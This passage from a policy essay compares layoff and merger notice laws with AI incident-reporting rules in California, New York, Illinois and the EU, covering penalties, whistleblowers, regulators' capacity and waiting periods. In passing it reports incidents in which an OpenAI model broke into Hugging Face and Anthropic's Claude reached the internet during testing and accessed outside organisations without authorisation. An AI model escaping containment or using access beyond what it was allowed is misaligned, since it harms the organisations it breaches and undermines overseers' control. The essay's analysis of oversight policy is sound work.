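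New Jersey, Hawaii and Maine require severance pay. New Jersey requires 90 days' notice and severance of a week's pay for each year of employment, according to the data seller WARN Firehose. Until April 2023, employers there owed this severance only if they gave too little notice. Now they owe it in every covered mass layoff, plus four more weeks' pay if they give too little notice.

The change is better for workers, who no longer have to prove that notice was late to get severance. But it probably weakened employers' incentive to give notice. Under the old rule, an employer could avoid owing ten weeks' pay to a worker with ten years' service by giving notice on time. Under the new rule, it owes the ten weeks either way, and only four more if it stays silent. A legislature could require severance in every layoff and preserve the incentive by setting the extra payment for short notice well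 above the wages the employer saves.

### Daily penalties for mergers

A company that violates HSR can owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). The maximum normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026. A government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data, so the White House budget office told all agencies to keep their 2025 penalties (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

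Under a daily penalty, filing can be cheaper than silence even when a penalty is unlikely. Suppose filing costs a company $500,000 in fees, lawyers' bills and a month's delay. If it closes the deal without filing and the government finds out a year later, the maximum penalty is 365 × $53,088, or $19.4 million. Filing is then cheaper if the chance of paying the full penalty is above about 2.6%. Under WARN, an employer with no use for the workers' labor saves money by keeping silent even if it has a 90% chance of being made to pay.

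The agencies also punish firms that file but act too soon, which antitrust lawyers call gun jumping. In 2025 the FTC obtained a record $5.68 million from companies in an oil deal involving Verdun and XCL Resources. It alleged that they had coordinated business decisions and shared competitively sensitive information before the waiting period ended, and that the violation lasted 94 days (Demetriou, in *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty*). The penalty works out to about $60,000 a day, which is above the maximum for one company because each company in a deal is liable for its own violation.

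The record civil penalty for not filing a merger notice at all is $12 million, in a case the FTC announced in July 2026. Edwards Lifesciences, a heart valve maker, bought a smaller device company from Genesis MedTech in July 2024 for $115 million. The government alleged that Edwards and Genesis deliberately structured the deal to avoid a filing (A&O Shearman's *DOJ and FTC Extract Record $12 Million in Civil Penalties*). Edwards was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, the smaller company's only US competitor for one kind of heart valve device. According to the FTC, Edwards feared that a filing would delay the first purchase (Steptoe's *Below the Threshold, Not Above the Law*). Weil's *Mind the Threshold* reports that Edwards told JenaValve it wouldn't file because the price was "below the threshold! Intentional".

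The two penalties, $10 million for Edwards and $2 million for Genesis, together equal about a tenth of the price. Both are well below the maximum, which could have been almost $39 million for each company if the violation lasted the full two years until the settlement. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, also requires Edwards to give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying any stake in a company that sells or is testing such devices, however small the deal. This requirement lasts five years and could deter a company that expects to keep buying competitors more than the fine does. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026) adds that Edwards must set up an antitrust compliance programme.

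### Does nearly everyone file?

Lawyers and economists generally assume, with good reason, that companies report almost every merger that HSR covers. Buyer and seller both have to file and both risk a penalty, so each side's lawyers have a reason to insist on filing. Merger contracts usually make the end of the waiting period a condition of closing. Banks don't want to finance an illegal deal. Officials, competitors and customers can also read about large deals in the news.

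But none of this measures compliance. The best direct evidence is Wollmann's study of dialysis clinics, which found filings for 99% of the purchases he predicted were reportable. Most of those were sales of whole chains, which would be the hardest deals to hide. The sale of a private company at a price just above the threshold, without a bank loan or a press release, would be much easier to miss, and we can infer little about such deals from the 99%.

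The agencies usually bring no more than a few penalty cases a year, while companies reported 1,637 mergers in 2020. The small number of cases could mean that almost everyone files or that the agencies rarely find those who don't. They found Edwards' earlier deal only because they were already investigating its attempt to buy the competitor JenaValve, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*.

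Some failures to file are honest mistakes. In some past cases, executives crossed the threshold by receiving shares in their own company as pay, with no merger lawyers to warn them. The agencies let a firm that discovers such a mistake file late with an explanation, and they don't normally seek a penalty the first time. This policy is sensible because each further day of delay adds to the possible penalty, while a firm that reports promptly usually pays nothing.

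I therefore expect compliance to be high for large deals and much less certain for small private ones. High compliance depends on features that AI incidents mostly lack. An incident inside an AI company involves no second party with its own lawyers and duty to report, and no loan depends on whether the company reports it.

### What silence costs an AI developer

| Law | Who can bring a case | Most that a missing notice can cost | Does the maximum rise with delay? |
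|---|---|---|---|
| WARN | Workers, unions, local governments | 60 days' pay and benefits per worker, plus $30,000 | Only until the 60 days run out |
| HSR | The federal government | $53,088 a day for each company | Yes, every day |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York and Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
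| EU, AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission considers duration when it sets the fine |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum would be about 11 days' revenue for the same company. Even for a developer with $500 million a year, which only just counts as large, California's maximum is 0.2% of revenue.

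Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost contracts and legal trouble, and the state has a 20% chance of discovering an unreported one. The expected fine for staying silent would be at most $200,000, so the fine alone gives the developer no reason to report. Under the EU's maximum, the expected fine for a company with a €10 billion turnover would be €60 million at the same 20% chance. The Commission may well impose much less, but silence would be cheaper than reporting only if the fine were below a tenth of the maximum.

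The $5 million figure could be far too high, because the states keep incident reports confidential. Besides the fine, a developer caught hiding an incident could lose customers and face lawsuits under other laws. In its suit against OpenAI, for instance, California is seeking the profits from the practices it challenges. These risks probably matter more to the largest developers than anything in SB 53.

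Without a daily penalty, a developer that has missed the 15-day deadline gains little by reporting on day 16. A report that is a day late and one that is a year late each break the duty once, with the same $1 million limit, although a court can consider how severe the violation is. New York and Illinois charge by the day for a missing company disclosure statement, but at $1,000 a day the penalty would take almost three years to reach $1 million. If failing to report an incident carried a daily penalty that grew to a percentage of revenue, late developers would have a reason to report quickly.

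Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Letting others sue would add little by itself, because one person would struggle to prove a loss from a report the state never received. WARN avoids this difficulty by giving each worker a fixed sum, but its private suits still fail when claims are small or the employer is insolvent. The largest AI developers are easy to find and can afford to pay, so an official with enough staff and the power to seek a serious penalty should do better against them than private lawsuits have against failing factories.

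That official also needs a way to look inside the company. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, so California depends on the Attorney General to investigate and issue subpoenas, as happened with OpenAI. Such investigations usually start after something has already become public. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and it can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An auditor who compared a sample of a developer's internal alerts with its reports to the state could detect missing reports without waiting for a leak.

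### Employees who speak up

Workers find out that an employer has skipped a WARN notice when they lose their jobs. When an AI developer doesn't report an incident, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

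The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices agents using machines they shouldn't may not be covered, and neither may a salesperson who hears a customer complain. An outside contractor who tests models for the developer would not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

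California's general labor law already protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. That would cover an engineer who reported that the company had hidden a critical safety incident. The gap is for conduct that is dangerous but may be legal, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that this can be a large category. The state said that the incident didn't require a report. An engineer outside the safety team who went to the Attorney General about it might have argued that breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but that argument is too uncertain for someone deciding whether to risk a career.

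EU rules protect people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn about through their work. The protection depends on each member state's law, so it would probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

None of the state AI laws rewards whistleblowers the way American securities law does. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so it wouldn't qualify under that rule. Even if it did, the reward would be at most $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade many highly paid AI engineers to risk their careers. Higher penalties would also make it possible to pay people enough to reveal what a company has hidden.

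### Europe's first cases

The Commission may be the first authority to test an AI law's penalties against a leading developer. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are at issue: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and unauthorised access to three outside organisations by Anthropic's Claude model, which had reached the internet during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

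On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

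The AI Act may not apply, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems reasonable if the escaped model was already on the EU market, because its provider has to manage its risks however it is using the model, but it is much weaker for an unreleased model.

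If the investigations go ahead, they will probably concern how the companies controlled their models, since both had disclosed the incidents. Other developers would then learn little about what happens to those that stay silent, but they will notice if the companies that came forward pay close to the maximum fine. European cartel law addresses this problem by allowing the first member of a cartel to report it to escape the fine entirely, and others that cooperate to get a reduction. The Commission could publish a discount on fines for developers that report an incident promptly and fully, and reserve the highest fines for those that hide one.

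## What recipients do with notices

Enforcement can make a firm send a notice, but the notice helps only if it changes what the recipient does. A worker can start looking for a job before the pay stops, and an antitrust official can investigate a merger before it closes. It is much less clear what an emergency office in California would do with a report about an AI model.

### Do warned workers find jobs sooner?

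Some American employers gave notice voluntarily before WARN, so economists could use the national survey of displaced workers to compare those who got notice with those who didn't. John Addison and Pedro Portugal found in 1987 that workers with notice spent less time unemployed. A year later, Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson found that workers with notice more often went straight into a new job, but that notice didn't shorten unemployment for those who did become unemployed, or raise later wages. Christopher Ruhm used a later round of the survey, which asked specifically about written notice. He found that notice had modest effects on time out of work, but in a 1994 article he reported that workers with long written notice earned about a tenth more.

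Notice could help people avoid unemployment without shortening the average spell if it mostly helps those who would have found work quickly anyway. Suppose a plant lays off 100 people, of whom 50 would need 8 weeks to find a job and 50 would need 30 weeks. Without notice, the average spell is 19 weeks. With notice, 30 of the quick finders get a job before the layoff and never become unemployed. The average spell among the remaining 70 is then almost 24 weeks, although nobody is worse off.

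A harder problem is that employers that gave notice differed from those that didn't. A large unionised factory with steady finances was more likely to warn its staff than a small firm about to go bankrupt, and its workers probably had different skills and prospects. Researchers can adjust for age, schooling, industry and past wages, but not for everything an employer knows about its staff. These studies therefore can't show how much of the difference in workers' outcomes came from the notice.

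### The Swedish age rule

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses a better comparison. Many Swedish collective agreements give white-collar workers with ten years' service an extra six months of notice if they are over 55. Workers just under and just over 55 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the rule. The study covers private-sector workers aged 52 to 58 who received layoff notices between 2005 and 2016. Employers could have skewed the comparison by hurrying to dismiss people before their 55th birthdays, but the number of notified workers doesn't jump at that age.

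Workers just over 55 got 2.6 months more notice than those just under 55, who got about 6.7 months. The older group stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost 1.3 fewer months out of work over the next two years. Both groups started new jobs at about the same time, but the older workers took an average pay cut of 6.1%, compared with 9.3% for the younger ones. The wage gap closed within two years as the younger group moved on to better jobs.

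Some employers paid severance instead of giving the full notice, so the gains could have come from the money. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the two effects with a second comparison, among people under 55. Swedish unions bargain for everyone in a layoff, so these people get more severance when more of their laid-off colleagues are over 55. An extra month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months and raised the next wage by 1.7%. Severance worth about a month's salary lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise wages. Notice seems to work because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Each unit of search by an employed person was 12% to 25% more likely to lead to a job than the same search by an unemployed person.

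Notice is costly for employers. The study compared the revenue of firms that had similar layoffs but owed different amounts of notice, and estimated that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after notification. Employers also delayed some layoffs that should have happened sooner, which cost about a third of a month's earnings per worker. The gains from notice were about 1.2 months of earnings, or about 0.3 months after subtracting the costs. The cost estimates required stronger assumptions than the benefit estimates, so the net gain to the economy is much less certain than the well-established benefit to workers.

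The size of the effect may not carry over to WARN. The Swedish rule adds notice for older office workers who already have more than six months, while WARN gives 60 days to people who might otherwise get none. Each of the first 60 days could easily be worth more than a day in the eighth month, but the study can't show this. Legislators can at least lengthen the notice workers receive. New York's 90-day rule did so by about as much as it required, according to the Cleveland Fed (2024).

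American employers' opinions roughly fit this picture. In the survey that Morra presented, 47% of employers said notice had helped their laid-off workers, and 29% reported lower productivity. The 47% is a weak measure of benefit because employers seldom keep track of former staff in their next jobs, though they have no obvious reason to overstate it.

The Swedish study also explains why a law is needed. Suppose notice would cost an employer $3,000 in lost output and be worth $5,000 to the worker. The employer bears the cost and gets none of the benefit, so it gives notice only if a law requires it. If notice would instead cost the employer $8,000, both sides do better if it pays the worker $6,000 to go without. This makes the pay-in-lieu deals that GAO found under WARN look less like evasion, at least from the worker's side. A developer that hides an AI incident can't make such a deal with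 the people it puts at risk, because nobody knows who they are.

Notice also lets the state's "rapid response" staff visit a workplace before the workers leave and become harder to find. There is much less evidence on whether these visits help. The notices also create other work for state offices, which GAO calculated received thousands of questions a year about how the law applied.

### Forecasting job losses

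A WARN notice includes a date, a place and a number of workers, and many states publish theirs, so the notices can be used as economic data, though Congress didn't intend WARN for that purpose. *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hernandez-Murillo and Krolikowski, 2020) describes how, when the pandemic began, the usual layoff figures came out too rarely, lacked detail on place and industry, or included duplicate and fraudulent claims. WARN notices were available within weeks.

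Krolikowski and Lunsford began collecting notices in 2019. They took them from state websites, officials and archived web pages, removed revised notices to avoid counting workers twice, and added up the workers affected in each state each month. Michigan's records begin in 1990 and California's in 2006, and some states publish notices within days while others take months, so a simple national total would jump whenever a state joined the data and drop whenever one published late.

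Their solution is a statistical model in which one national trend drives every state's notices:

*z(s,t) = λ(s) × f(t) + e(s,t)*

*f(t) = A × f(t−1) + u(t)*

*z(s,t)* is how far notices in state *s* are above or below their usual level in month *t*, in logs and adjusted for the season. *f(t)* is the national trend, which Krolikowski and Lunsford call the "WARN factor". *λ(s)* is the state's sensitivity to that trend, and *e(s,t)* is local noise, such as one airline's huge layoff. The second equation makes the trend persist from month to month, with *u(t)* as the new shock. If Ohio and Michigan have reported a surge and Texas hasn't published yet, the model estimates the trend from Ohio and Michigan instead of treating Texas as zero. The final series covers 28 states and starts in July 1996.

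The series of WARN notices tracks other measures of large layoffs well. Its correlation with layoffs in the government's survey is 0.81 for workplaces with 50 or more employees, but only 0.38 for smaller ones, which WARN mostly exempts. In the 2008 recession, notices rose sharply in October, two months before layoffs in that survey did. At the state level, notices covering an extra 1,000 workers predicted about 270 more claims for unemployment benefits the next month and about 2,100 fewer jobs over two months. That job loss is larger than the layoffs in the notices, so notices seem to be a sign of wider trouble in a state.

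The notices improve unemployment forecasts modestly. For 2008 to 2019, Krolikowski and Lunsford made each month's forecast of the unemployment rate using only data for earlier months. Adding the notices improved forecasts more than two months ahead, though many of the gains were only marginally significant and the period contains just one recession. In 2020 the notices reduced the average error for the current month by about 7% in the best model, but the error was still enormous because the models' earlier data included nothing like that spring.

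Forecasting from notices worked even though most covered employers appear to ignore the law. A forecaster needs only a fairly steady share of layoffs to be reported, so that a rise in notices means a rise in layoffs, while an enforcer needs to know about each missing notice. AI reports will be much harder to use for forecasting. Before the pandemic, the states in the sample received about 2,600 WARN notices a year, while a few dozen AI incident reports would give little evidence of a trend. But if American states required notices of training runs, officials could use them to see how fast the largest runs were growing, even if no single notice mattered much.

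### How merger officials sort filings

Staff at the FTC and the Justice Department screen each merger filing, often within days, and if it raises questions the two agencies agree which one will investigate. That agency may talk to customers and competitors and ask the companies for documents. It issues a second request only if it still has serious doubts. It can then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or sue, though sometimes the companies abandon the merger before it decides.

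The agencies' annual reports to Congress give these totals for four fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Mergers reported | Second requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 2.9% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 65 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.0% |

In 2020, about nine in ten merger filings received only an initial review. In 2022, the agencies counted 50 enforcement actions, including settlements and deals that companies abandoned, or about one for every 63 filings. Enforcement actions outnumbered the year's 47 second requests because cases can carry over from one year to the next and some concern mergers that needed no filing.

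Merger filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while second requests rose by about a third. At the 2020 rate, there would have been 103 second requests in 2021 instead of 65. Limited staff probably explains part of the gap. The FTC said in August 2021 that it couldn't keep up with the surge in filings, and it began warning some companies that its investigation would continue after they were free to close their deals. The boom may also have brought in more harmless deals. The 2023 figures slightly weaken the staffing explanation, because filings fell almost to their 2020 level but the share that drew second requests recovered only partly.

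In 2022 the agencies received about 13 new filings each working day. They could handle that many because the first review takes little work, companies submit their own analyses with the form, and officials can demand much more information about the few deals that worry them. A filing that leads to no action still has some value if the duty to file discourages harmful mergers, as Wollmann's results suggest.

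### Who gets to read the notices

The main benefit of publishing WARN notices is that people other than the official recipients can use them. Reporters used them to identify the employers that had left New York's automation box blank, and economists at the Cleveland Fed built their forecasts from them. Suppliers and nearby businesses can prepare as well. But publicity also gives employers that fear headlines a reason to give notice late, answer vaguely, or give no notice at all.

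Merger filings are confidential by law, and companies would be very unlikely to hand over documents about their competitors and pricing plans if those competitors could read them. Outsiders therefore can't easily check who filed, as Wollmann found with dialysis deals. The customers who know a market best may not hear of a private deal until an official phones them. The agencies partly make up for the secrecy by publishing yearly statistics on how many filings arrive and how many lead to action.

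California chose something close to the merger model. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law. The Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That list doesn't include other AI developers or regulators in New York or Illinois. Cal OES could still issue a general warning without sharing the report, but the section doesn't require it to.

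From January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES has to review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public, so the yearly report could leave the public's reports out. The yearly report also covers only events that meet the legal definition, so it might not include the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, which the state has said didn't qualify.

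Anonymity is hard to protect when so few companies train the largest models. If Cal OES's summary described a model breaking into a company that hosts datasets, every reader would know whose model it was, so Cal OES may leave out anything interesting. NASA removes names and other identifying details from pilots' reports before putting them in a public database, and this protects pilots' anonymity because there are hundreds of thousands of them.

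CalMatters (2025) reported that critics complained SB 53 stops short of full public visibility. Publishing some reports in full would be a mistake, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. Secrecy is also likely to make developers more candid, and the law's small fines give them little other reason to be. But the case for permanent secrecy is weak, because the state could publish each report after a year with security details removed. By then, most weaknesses would have been fixed and the news would do the company less harm. Publication would also let outsiders compare what a developer told the state with what emerged later.

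Developers sometimes publish more than the state can. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers incidents that OpenAI disclosed itself. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but the company decides which incidents to include.

### Who reads the AI reports

In California, reports arrive through a portal on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center mainly shares information about cyber threats, and the Governor of California (2026) listed expanding its role among the state's recent steps on security. It is a reasonable place to send reports of stolen weights or hacking models, but it's unclear whether its staff can judge if a model deceived its developer. The state hasn't published how many of them handle AI reports or how many reports have come in. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* includes past reports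 on the center's spending and activities, and similar reports would be an obvious place to publish the staff numbers.

The office has hired at least one specialist. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, has since moved from Oxford to Cal OES, according to the author list that Ziosi and colleagues published. Another of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Three career moves are weak evidence, but the state does have to compete for such people with the companies whose reports it reads.

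Cal OES's workload is small for now. If eight large developers each sent a summary of internal risks every three months and all developers together reported 20 incidents a year, it would receive 52 documents a year, or one a week. A handful of people could read every one closely. Following up would be harder, because SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand more information, as an antitrust official with doubts about a merger can by issuing a second request. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", so it doesn't have to correct one that has become misleading. In the Hugging Face case, most of the troubling details came out more than a month after OpenAI's first disclosure.

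Developers must report imminent danger within 24 hours, but they can report it to any suitable police or public safety agency, so the most urgent reports may not reach Cal OES first. That makes sense if the danger is local, such as a threat to one hospital. But a county sheriff who learned that a model was copying itself between data centres would probably not know whom to call. The law could easily fix this by requiring the developer to send Cal OES a copy of the report.

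The summaries of risks from internal use have the fewest readers. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, the provision on sharing reports with lawmakers and federal officials doesn't mention them, and the yearly public summary covers only incidents. Tight security is sensible because many of these summaries deal with unreleased models, but federal specialists who test models for dangerous abilities could judge much better than an emergency office whether a developer's assessment was sound.

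A California Assembly analysis of the bill said the reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The state can now track them but has few means of addressing them, though that may change. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable and to require a "kill switch", reviving an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting proposals, released on 18 November, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

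The Legislature would have to act on these recommendations. A shutdown power would give incident reports an obvious use, but 15 days is far too long to wait in an emergency. The 24-hour reports would have to go straight to whoever could order a shutdown. That office would also need engineers who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm, since stopping a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Wider reporting would add to the load, perhaps raising it from one document a week to hundreds, and the office would then have to sort reports as the merger agencies do. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to triage incident information. Two laws that Newsom signed this year could help. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

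New York's office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and will start receiving reports in January. Since 2017 the department has required those firms to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to recognize and follow up on a hurried first report. It knows much less about frontier models. The department charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Charging AI developers in the same way would let the new office hire specialists without competing for money from the state's general budget.

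The EU's AI Office is the best equipped of the three. The Commission has said that the office employs more than 125 people, although many of them promote AI or work on other parts of the law. The office can demand documents and test models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. But it hasn't published how many notices or incident reports it has received. Merger officials have published such figures every year for decades without exposing any company's secrets.

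California's first yearly summary could include more than the law requires. Besides the number of incidents, Cal OES could publish how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how long after discovery they arrived, and how many led it to warn someone, ask for more information or refer a case to the Attorney General. If no reports led to any of these actions, the Legislature should know that before it asks developers for more reports.

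## Waiting periods and notices before release

Even an expert official can do little with a notice that arrives after the event. WARN and HSR both require notice in advance, for different purposes. WARN's 60 days give workers and the state time to prepare, but the plant can close even if they object. HSR's waiting period gives officials time to decide whether to ask a court to stop the merger, and companies that merge before it ends risk a daily penalty.

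HSR is still much weaker than a licence, because merging companies may go ahead unless an official objects in time, while a firm that needs a licence must wait for approval. American merger law has sometimes used the stricter rule. In July 2021, as Wollmann describes, the FTC resumed requiring companies that had pursued anticompetitive mergers to get its approval, for at least ten years, before buying again in the same markets.

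### From filing to closing

Suppose two companies agree on a $400 million merger and file on 1 March. If neither agency objects, the waiting period ends on 31 March, and the companies then have a year to complete the deal. They can ask for early clearance, which the agencies may grant as soon as they see no problem. The law requires public notice of each early clearance, so companies that want to keep a deal private may prefer to wait the full period.

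If officials are still unsure in late March, the buyer can withdraw the filing and refile within two business days without paying a second fee. This gives the agency another 30 days, and the delay is often worthwhile for the buyer if it avoids a second request.

If the agency issues a second request on 31 March, the companies can't close the merger until 30 days after both have supplied the material. They finish on 31 July if collecting their emails, price data and plans takes four months, and the waiting period ends on 30 August. The agency has to sue, settle or let them close by then, but it usually asks for more time. Under the FTC's model timing agreement, companies promise not to close for 60 to 90 days after they comply, instead of 30. Companies often accept because officials who run out of time may sue.

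The statute limits how long the agency can take at each stage, but the length of the longest stage depends mostly on how much information the agency requests and how quickly the companies provide it.

### What the wait costs

For a harmless deal, the main costs are the fee, which starts at around $30,000, the lawyers, and the month's wait. If a merger will save the companies $24 million a year, each month of waiting costs them about $2 million. Early clearance can cut the wait to a couple of weeks, but the agencies suspended it in February 2021, when filings were surging, and didn't bring it back until 2025. In between, nearly every harmless deal had to wait the full period.

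Second requests cost far more, with a median of $4.3 million each in a survey of antitrust practitioners published in 2014. At that rate, the 48 second requests of 2020 would have cost about $206 million, more than the $139.3 million that the FTC's longer form was expected to add for all filers combined. In recent years, the law firm Dechert has found that significant US merger investigations take close to a year on average.

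Some companies abandon their deals while waiting to close. The supermarket chain Kroger agreed to buy its rival Albertsons for $24.6 billion in October 2022. The FTC sued in February 2024, a federal judge blocked the deal that December, and Albertsons called it off the next day, 26 months after the announcement. The agencies count abandoned deals among their results, but an abandoned deal isn't always harmful, since financing can expire or a buyer can lose patience.

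Counts of blocked deals also miss the mergers that companies never propose, which Wollmann considers "orders-of-magnitude more important". But nobody can count the harmless deals that companies dropped to avoid the delay, either.

### Why it matters whether an action can be undone

A waiting period is most useful before an event that is hard to reverse. Undoing the El Paso merger took 17 years. After a plant closes, the owner sells the machines and the workers move away.

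Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them, and deleting the original file does not remove the copies. Most leading American models instead run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers only send questions to them. The developer can switch off such a model within hours, although that may disrupt customers who rely on it.

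Suppose one release in 100 has a serious flaw that officials would find in a two-week review, and that the flaw does $2 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts the model, notices the flaw after 10 days and withdraws the model, the damage is $20 million. If the developer published the weights and copies stay in use for three years, the damage is about $2.2 billion. Since only 1% of releases have such a flaw, the review prevents an average of $200,000 of damage per hosted model and about $22 million per published one. If the two-week delay costs $5 million, the review is worthwhile only for the published model.

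I made these numbers up, but the ratio between the two cases would be large under most assumptions. The exception is harm that happens at once. If someone uses a hosted model to shut down a power grid on the first day, withdrawing the model on the tenth day is too late to prevent the shutdown.

A developer that hosts its model can also release it in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving some models to selected partners first. This provides some of the benefit of a waiting period, because a small group tries the model while it is still easy to withdraw.

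### What the law requires before a release or internal use

No AI law in force in December 2026 has a waiting period.

| Event | What somebody outside the company receives | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Release in California (and in New York and Illinois from January 2027) | Public report on the developer's website, on the day of release at the latest | No |
| Internal use in the same states | Confidential summary of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; large developers only | No |
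| Training run above 10^25 FLOP in the EU | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No |
| Release in the EU | Under the voluntary code of practice, a report on the model's risks to the AI Office by the time of release | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |

SB 53, as published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also leaves a gap by giving large developers 30 days after a material change to their safety frameworks to publish the new version and justify the change. On a plain reading, a developer could weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker rules the next day, and explain the change a month later. A simple fix would be to require developers to publish the new framework before any release that relies on it.

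Illinois's outside audits won't delay a release either. They check a large developer's compliance once a year, as KPMG explains, so an auditor may first look at a model months after customers began using it.

Reporting on internal use is slower still. If a developer sends California a summary on 31 March and starts using a much stronger model internally on 1 April, the state may not hear about it until the end of June. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework has to cover how it assesses that risk, but SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an assessment of a particular model.

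In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model it called Model 2, which its staff were using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). People outside the company know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to publish a report that mentions it.

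The EU learns about large training runs early, sometimes months before release. But the AI Act mainly regulates models on the market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer would have trouble relying on that exemption if its unreleased model wrote much of the code for its commercial products, but would have a better argument if it used the model only for research.

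### The proposals of late 2026

California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. The Governor of California lists among them wider incident reporting, independent testing, an emergency shutdown power, baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, and verified plans for containing a model that gets out of control. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

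The governor's summary mentions no fixed waiting period, but mandatory testing before deployment would in practice make developers wait until the tester finished. HSR's timetable is useful here because it binds officials too. If California requires testing without a deadline, a slow or understaffed tester could delay a harmless model for months, and the state would have created something close to a licence without debating it.

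Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a law with an explicit waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for five parts, including risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. As quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the law would also bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for that model's first 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could lengthen. The government could block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.

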